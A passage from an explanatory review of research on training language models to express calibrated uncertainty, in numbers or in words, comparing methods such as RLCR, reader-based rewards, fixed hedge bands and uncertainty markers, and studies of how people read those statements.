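| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| The same model, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The same model, then Brier reward for confidence only | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model stated at least 90% confidence almost every time, and its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. RLCR brought the ECE close to zero and raised the AUROC to 0.69, with almost no loss of accuracy.

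Resolution improved less than calibration. A forecaster who always stated 62% would have a Brier score of about 0.235, only 0.025 worse than RLCR. Since RLCR's calibration error must have been close to zero, its resolution was little more than a tenth of the maximum. The ordinary model's token probabilities ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so the training may mostly have taught the model to express information it already had.

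The third row shows that even a proper score can produce good calibration without much resolution. Damani and colleagues started from the ordinary model, which already stated high confidence everywhere, and applied the Brier reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states confidence. The ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but the AUROC rose only to 0.53, although separating right answers from wrong ones more clearly would have increased the reward. The Brier score was no better than that from always stating the base rate.

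On mathematics, RLCR had the same ECE (0.10) as a separate model trained to predict whether answers were right, but a much lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). Training the model before RLCR on 500 worked examples of how to examine a solution for possible errors raised its AUROC to 0.78.

It is less clear whether better separation carries over to new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the model trained on HotpotQA kept an AUROC of 0.68, while its ECE rose to 0.21. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the opposite for models trained with proper scores to judge scientific evidence, whose calibration transferred between fields but whose discrimination did not. The base rate may explain the difference. Half of the scientific claims were supported, so a model that learned to centre its probabilities on 50% could stay calibrated in a new field.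 The model's accuracy varied widely across the question sets that Damani and colleagues used.

### Habits that training does not break

After RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B stated confidences across the whole scale, many of them between 40% and 80%. But when Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same reward, its confidences stayed clustered, and the three most common values still made up about two thirds of all responses. They measured variety with an effective number of values, which equals the actual number if the model uses all its values equally often. It was only about seven after training.

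Wang and colleagues explain this by the confidence values the model tended to state before training, which they call its confidence prior. GRPO learns only from responses that the model writes. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 out of 100 attempts and 50% in the other one. A group of eight responses then has only an 8% chance of including a 50% forecast. They prove that the average push towards a value is proportional to how often the model already states it. In this example, the push towards 50% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated both values equally often.

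The habits a model starts with may also explain the contrast with Qwen2.5-7B, which Damani and colleagues trained from a base version not yet trained to act as an assistant. When they applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B themselves, the gains on HotpotQA were much smaller. ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

Wang and colleagues propose changing the habit before reinforcement learning begins. In their method, CalibSFT, the model answers each training question 50 times, and each response is assigned a new confidence. This is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the response was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model solves a question in 40% of its attempts, right answers get 70% and wrong ones 20%. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, imitating the reasoning only where the answer was right.

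| Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics questions | Effective number of values | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.344 | 0.719 |
| RLCR | 6.9 | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 49.4 | 0.086 | 0.863 |

RLCR alone raised AUROC considerably on these tests, even though AUROC had stalled during training. This may be because training kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and right answers to such questions are hard to tell from wrong ones. The clustered values therefore limited progress but did not prevent it entirely. On eight sets of general questions, the warm-up cut the ECE from 0.312 to 0.182 but raised AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.713.

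The warm-up seems to have improved the ranking by giving the model practice in assigning low confidence to wrong answers. The wider spread of values was probably not the cause. Seven well-placed values would lose only about 2% of the resolution if chances were evenly spread. When Wang and colleagues tested the warm-up without equal numbers of examples for each value, before any reinforcement learning, the effective number of values dropped from 30 to 3, but AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.817 against 0.799.

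The number of values the format allows had a similarly limited effect. After the warm-up and RLCR, AUROC on mathematics was 0.796 when the model could choose from only three words, 0.841 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, 0.861 with probabilities in steps of five percentage points, and 0.863 with steps of one point.

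## Training models to state uncertainty in words

The idea of training a language model to express its uncertainty in text goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans's *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They measured how often GPT-3 solved each of many types of arithmetic problem, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples) to state its success rate on a problem's type as its confidence in each answer. One version wrote a percentage, and another chose one of five labels, each covering 20 percentage points.

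Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express confidence with five arbitrary labels, the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", rather than ordinary hedges. They also tried labels from "lowest" to "highest", but the names worked very slightly better. All problems of one type shared a label in training, so the model could not learn from the examples to tell right answers from wrong ones within a type.

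Lin and colleagues tested the model on two new sets of problems. On multiplication and division, verbal labels scored 0.127 and percentages 0.155, where lower is better. The published figures imply that always stating the set's base rate would have scored 0.146. On problems with several right answers, the labels scored 0.290 and the percentages 0.220, compared with an implied 0.244 for the base rate. Each format therefore beat the base rate on only one set. The study left forecasting to future work and did not require anyone to interpret the labels.

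### Scoring the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model using a reader's forecasts. The model writes a paragraph on a topic. The reader then gets a question about that topic and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

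The trivia questions came from TriviaQA. Claude 2 turned each one into an open-ended request, for example to write about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea (*Treasure Island*). The model, Llama 2 7B, then went through two stages of training.

In summary distillation, Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. Claude merged each set into one paragraph that expressed confidence in each claim, as a percentage or in words, according to how many of the eight paragraphs made that claim. Llama then learned to write the merged paragraph directly.

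The second stage was reinforcement learning on another 40,000 questions. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so two small models replaced them. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each answer a probability. Both were trained on Claude's forecasts for another 20,000 questions, for which Claude was told to ignore what it already knew.

Because the simulated reader rates each answer separately, its probabilities need not add up to 100%. A paragraph could earn a perfect reward by making every candidate sound certain. Band and colleagues therefore subtract five times the gap between the sum and 100% from the reward, and prove that the score is proper with any multiplier above one. A paragraph that names one answer at 60% and no alternatives loses 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. The model can avoid this loss either by naming the alternatives or by sounding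 surer than it should.

### Which distinctions earn a reward

Suppose a model answers questions that each have two possible answers. The answer it favours has a 70% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 90% chance on the other half. If the model writes "likely" every time and the reader takes this to mean 80%, the average reward is −0.500. If it writes "likely" for the first half and "very likely" for the second, and the reader takes these to mean 70% and 90%, the average reward rises to −0.468.

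If the model writes "likely" and "probable" instead, and the reader takes both as 80%, the reward stays at −0.500 because the reader cannot recover the distinction the model made. A private code therefore does not raise the reward, though it can score well when an evaluator fits the words' values to the outcomes. The reward also does not limit how fine the distinctions can be, since the model may write "about 92%" if that helps the reader.

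Band and colleagues note that many of the trained model's confidence statements are percentages. In a sample biography of a racing car designer, the model gave three claims confidences of 75%, 50% and 90%, and also used phrases such as "I believe" and "I am uncertain". The results are therefore evidence about a mixture of numbers and words, and they concern facts rather than future events.

The table shows accuracy, then ECE, for the answer the reader considered most probable. The comparison model was trained with reinforcement learning for accuracy alone.

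| Questions and reader | Trained for accuracy | Summary distillation | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Claude | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Trivia, people | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Science exams, Claude | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedicine, Claude | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |

Both stages improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and the gains extended to subjects outside the training data, though calibration in biomedicine was still poor. Prompting alone could also produce good calibration. With eight of the merged paragraphs as examples in its prompt, GPT-4 reached an ECE of 0.119 and 80.4% accuracy on trivia.

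However, the comparison exaggerates the method's advantage. The model trained for accuracy did not express confidence, so Band and colleagues counted each of its answers as 100% certain, which made its ECE equal to its error rate. A reader who assigned 63% to each answer would have had an ECE of almost zero on trivia without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Band and colleagues are aware of this problem and show graphs in which the trained model's confidence covers a wide range and accuracy rises with it. The statements must therefore have some resolution, but the published tables do not measure it. Band and colleagues used a proper score as the reward, but chose among the five best versions of the model by lowest ECE, which ignores resolution.

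### When people read differently from the simulated reader

The model learns to choose words based on how the reader that scores it interprets them, but people may interpret them differently. Petridis and colleagues found that language models take "possible" to mean about 51% and people take it to mean about 37%. A model trained with such a language model as its simulated reader would learn to write "possible" for claims with a 51% chance. People's estimates for those claims would then be about 14 points too low, which would add about 0.02 to their Brier score, all of it calibration error.

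Other mismatches between the simulated reader and human readers would reduce resolution. If the simulated reader took "probable" as stronger than "likely", training could reward the model for a distinction that most people would miss. The simulated reader might also know the answers and, like the models that Belem and colleagues tested, interpret false statements as expressing less confidence. It would then partly separate true from false claims by itself, and would reward a vague paragraph for information that the paragraph does not contain. The instruction to ignore background knowledge may not fully prevent this.

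The test with human readers is somewhat reassuring, because their ECE of 0.116 was close to Claude's 0.108. But these readers were carefully selected. Of 117 crowdworkers, 32 passed a first test and 15 were chosen after a second. Band and colleagues then dropped five whose judgements had come to agree poorly with Claude's. Even then, the correlation between human and simulated confidence was only 0.63 for the fully trained model, compared with 0.89 between people on a small subset. People evidently read something in the text the same way as each other but differently from Claude. Readers are unlikely to disagree in this way about percentages, so a model that used only words might well do worse.

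### Later work with readers

*LACIE* (2024) also trains a model with a simulated listener, but this listener only accepts or rejects each answer. Training favours responses that lead the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In a test with people, participants accepted the model's wrong answers 47% less often after training, and its right answers as often as before. If the model had only hedged more everywhere, they would have accepted fewer of its right answers too, so this is good evidence of better discrimination. But because the listener can only accept or reject, training does little to reward distinguishing a 70% chance from a 95% one.

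More recent methods, such as the rewriting by Yeh and colleagues, tend to keep the estimate of confidence separate from its wording. In event forecasting, *AlphaBet* (2026) cites the work on linguistic calibration but trains its agent to state probabilities as numbers. The agent gathers evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates, and each forecast is rewarded under a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. The reader-based reward isn't specific to trivia, so the same agent could instead write a paragraph and be rewarded by the score of the forecast a reader makes from it.

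### Fixed bands

A simpler approach is to decide in advance which hedge goes with which level of confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) had three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times. They measured confidence in an answer as the share of the other nine answers that did not contradict it. They used a table to convert this share into a hedge, had another language model work the hedge into the answer, and trained the original model on the results. The right-hand column shows how often the largest model then used each hedge on 932 new questions.

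| Confidence | Hedge | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible | 33.9% |
| 10–20% | almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 20–30% | unlikely | 3.0% |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 40–55% | possible | 7.2% |
| 55–70% | likely | 6.4% |
| 70–80% | quite likely | 3.0% |
| 80–90% | very likely | 7.5% |
| 90–100% | certain | 1.8% |

The low hedges are so common because the questions are hard, and the model answered fewer than a quarter of them correctly.

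The words cannot have more resolution than the confidence estimates have after merging within the bands, however good the estimates are. If the estimates were perfect and evenly spread from 0% to 100%, the nine bands would lose only 0.0011, or 1.4% of the resolution. But if all the estimates fall within one band, all the resolution is lost. For example, if a strong model's answers have chances of being correct between 91% and 100%, it has to call every answer "certain", even if it knows each chance exactly. A user who wanted to check the riskiest tenth of the answers could not find them. Forecasts of rare events would lose resolution in the same way, because chances of 1% and 9% are both "impossible".

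In the experiment, the bands did little to limit resolution. Nine comparisons can give only ten different shares, from 0/9 to 9/9, and the table merges only 5/9 and 6/9, as "likely". The estimates were also noisy. If 85% of a model's possible answers are compatible with a given answer, all nine comparisons will still show compatibility 23% of the time, and the training example will then use the word "certain".

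Eikema and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is how closely a model's hedges match the consistency of its answers. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Training raised the largest model's score from 0.52 to 0.78. With another set of nine hedges it scored 0.80, so the exact words mattered little. A version that predicted a number instead scored 0.81, although it hardly ever gave a value below 10% or above 80%.

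None of these scores depends on whether the answers are right. As Eikema and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and calls it "certain" is perfectly faithful. The reader-based reward would penalise that answer heavily.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, object that training on simple hedged templates produces repetitive and unnatural text. They first train a model to attach a number to each sentence that matches how consistently its sampled responses agree with that sentence. The model also predicts how well its numbers will match, and training gives good responses up to twice the weight when this prediction was accurate. Another language model then replaces the numbers with hedges suited to the context. Human judges preferred the resulting wording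 to that of the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average. The method's main advantage for resolution is that the model produces the numbers first, so a developer could choose a finer vocabulary of hedges, or show the numbers themselves, without retraining the model.

### Teaching a small model to doubt

The choice of training examples can matter more than the vocabulary. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state the confidence implied by ten attempts at the same question. Before training, the model stated very high confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its AUROC was 0.554. Small models without special training typically state very high confidence in nearly all their answers.

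Cacioli's preregistered plan used 2,000 trivia questions. The model was to learn to say 5% if none of its ten attempts at a question was right and 95% if all ten were, with steps in between. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right.

Training on the filtered examples failed: AUROC fell to 0.509, practically the same as guessing, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. By removing the questions that the model usually got wrong, the filter had also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the best way to imitate the remaining examples was to say 95% every time. Under the rules set in advance, the project should have stopped there.

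Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from the model's token probabilities. When Cacioli shuffled the same confidence values at random among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement did not come from practising the format.

The rescued model used only two values. It gave 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. These counts give a resolution of 0.075, or 30% of the maximum, and a calibration error of 0.031. Its Brier score was therefore about 0.206, and replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would lower it to 0.175. The two values separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the whole percentage scale had before. The model probably settled on two values because 85% of its training questions had either zero or ten right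 attempts.

This improvement needs replication, and accuracy on trivia still fell to 49.7%. On a multiple-choice exam that was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The comparison with the ten attempts is also less informative than it looks, because the targets count correct attempts, which requires the answer key. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten attempts and concludes that the trained model recovered about three quarters of the available discrimination. Agreement among the attempts alone, which a model could measure without the key, would presumably discriminate less well.

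### A number at the end or a warning on the way

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared two versions of a model. One states a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer. The other writes `<uncertain>` wherever its reasoning seems unreliable.

The RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. On factual questions, training with this reward lowered the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors stated with confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%. At 35.8% accuracy, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.230, so resolution after training must be at least 0.064, or 28% of the maximum. Some of this resolution may come from giving lower confidences on a harder set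 of questions than on an easier one.

The marker has its own set of rewards.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right, a response earns 5p − 2(1 − p) on average without the marker and 3.5p with it. Using the marker earns more when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. An ideally trained model would therefore sort its answers into two categories, marked below that point and unmarked above it, and a reader could not tell a 60% answer from a 99% one. Different rewards would move the boundary but could not add a third category, although a model could in principle convey more by where and how often it used the marker.

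After this training, average accuracy on six sets of questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Part of the gain must come from formatting, because the share of responses ending with a proper answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%. The marker appeared in 59% of responses with wrong answers, up from 38%.

Guo and colleagues use the marker to decide when a system should look something up, with a probe of the model's activations making the final decision. This combination caught 88% of the wrong answers, and 83% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The second figure is less impressive given that about 71% of all answers on the six sets were wrong. On questions of that difficulty, a system that looked everything up would catch every error and be justified 71% of the time. The marker's real advantage is that it appears while the answer can still be corrected.

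### What a better-scored statement does for people

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested whether better-calibrated statements also teach people more. In the experiment, 300 novices judged images of white blood cells. The AI, an image classifier, was right 94% of the time, and its statements were numbers or plain labels. Participants first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged 100 more and saw the classifier's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new cells with no help.

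The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 100, which saw the same predictions in different forms. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.036. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, with an error of 0.005. The third saw just the predicted type of cell. Recalibration kept the order of the probabilities, so the recalibrated statements contained the same distinctions as the originals and would have had a Brier score about 0.03 better.

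But only the group that saw the original probabilities became better calibrated. At the start, when people in this group said 90%, the cell was of the cancerous type about 68% of the time, according to the average curve fitted to their answers. By the end, it was about 77% of the time. The cautious display seems to have worked because novices' estimates are too extreme, and a well-calibrated display of a very accurate classifier shows many extreme probabilities.

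Neither display clearly taught people to distinguish the cells better. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the group that saw the original probabilities, but this was only 0.006 more than in the group that saw no probabilities, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.014. The researchers also recalibrated everybody's answers to remove the effect of simply being more cautious. The spread of the recalibrated answers grew slightly, and about equally, in all three groups. People had learned from the classifier's probabilities how cautious to be in general, but not which cells called for more caution.

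The experiment measured what people retained after the AI was gone. Someone who can still see a good forecast can adopt it, and in that case the recalibrated number is better. So the result is not evidence against using proper scores to train forecasters, but it does mean that a statement with a better score may not lead its reader to a better judgement.

People may not treat a stated uncertainty as a probability even when they see it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people who checked a language model's answers, participants often treated the stated uncertainty as a cue to verify something rather than as a measure of how reliable the answer was. Some complained that they did not understand where the figures came from. The crowdworkers who tested the linguistically calibrated model were told to take each paragraph literally and set aside what they knew, so their forecasts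 show how much a cooperative reader can get from such text. Readers who skim or distrust the model may get much less.
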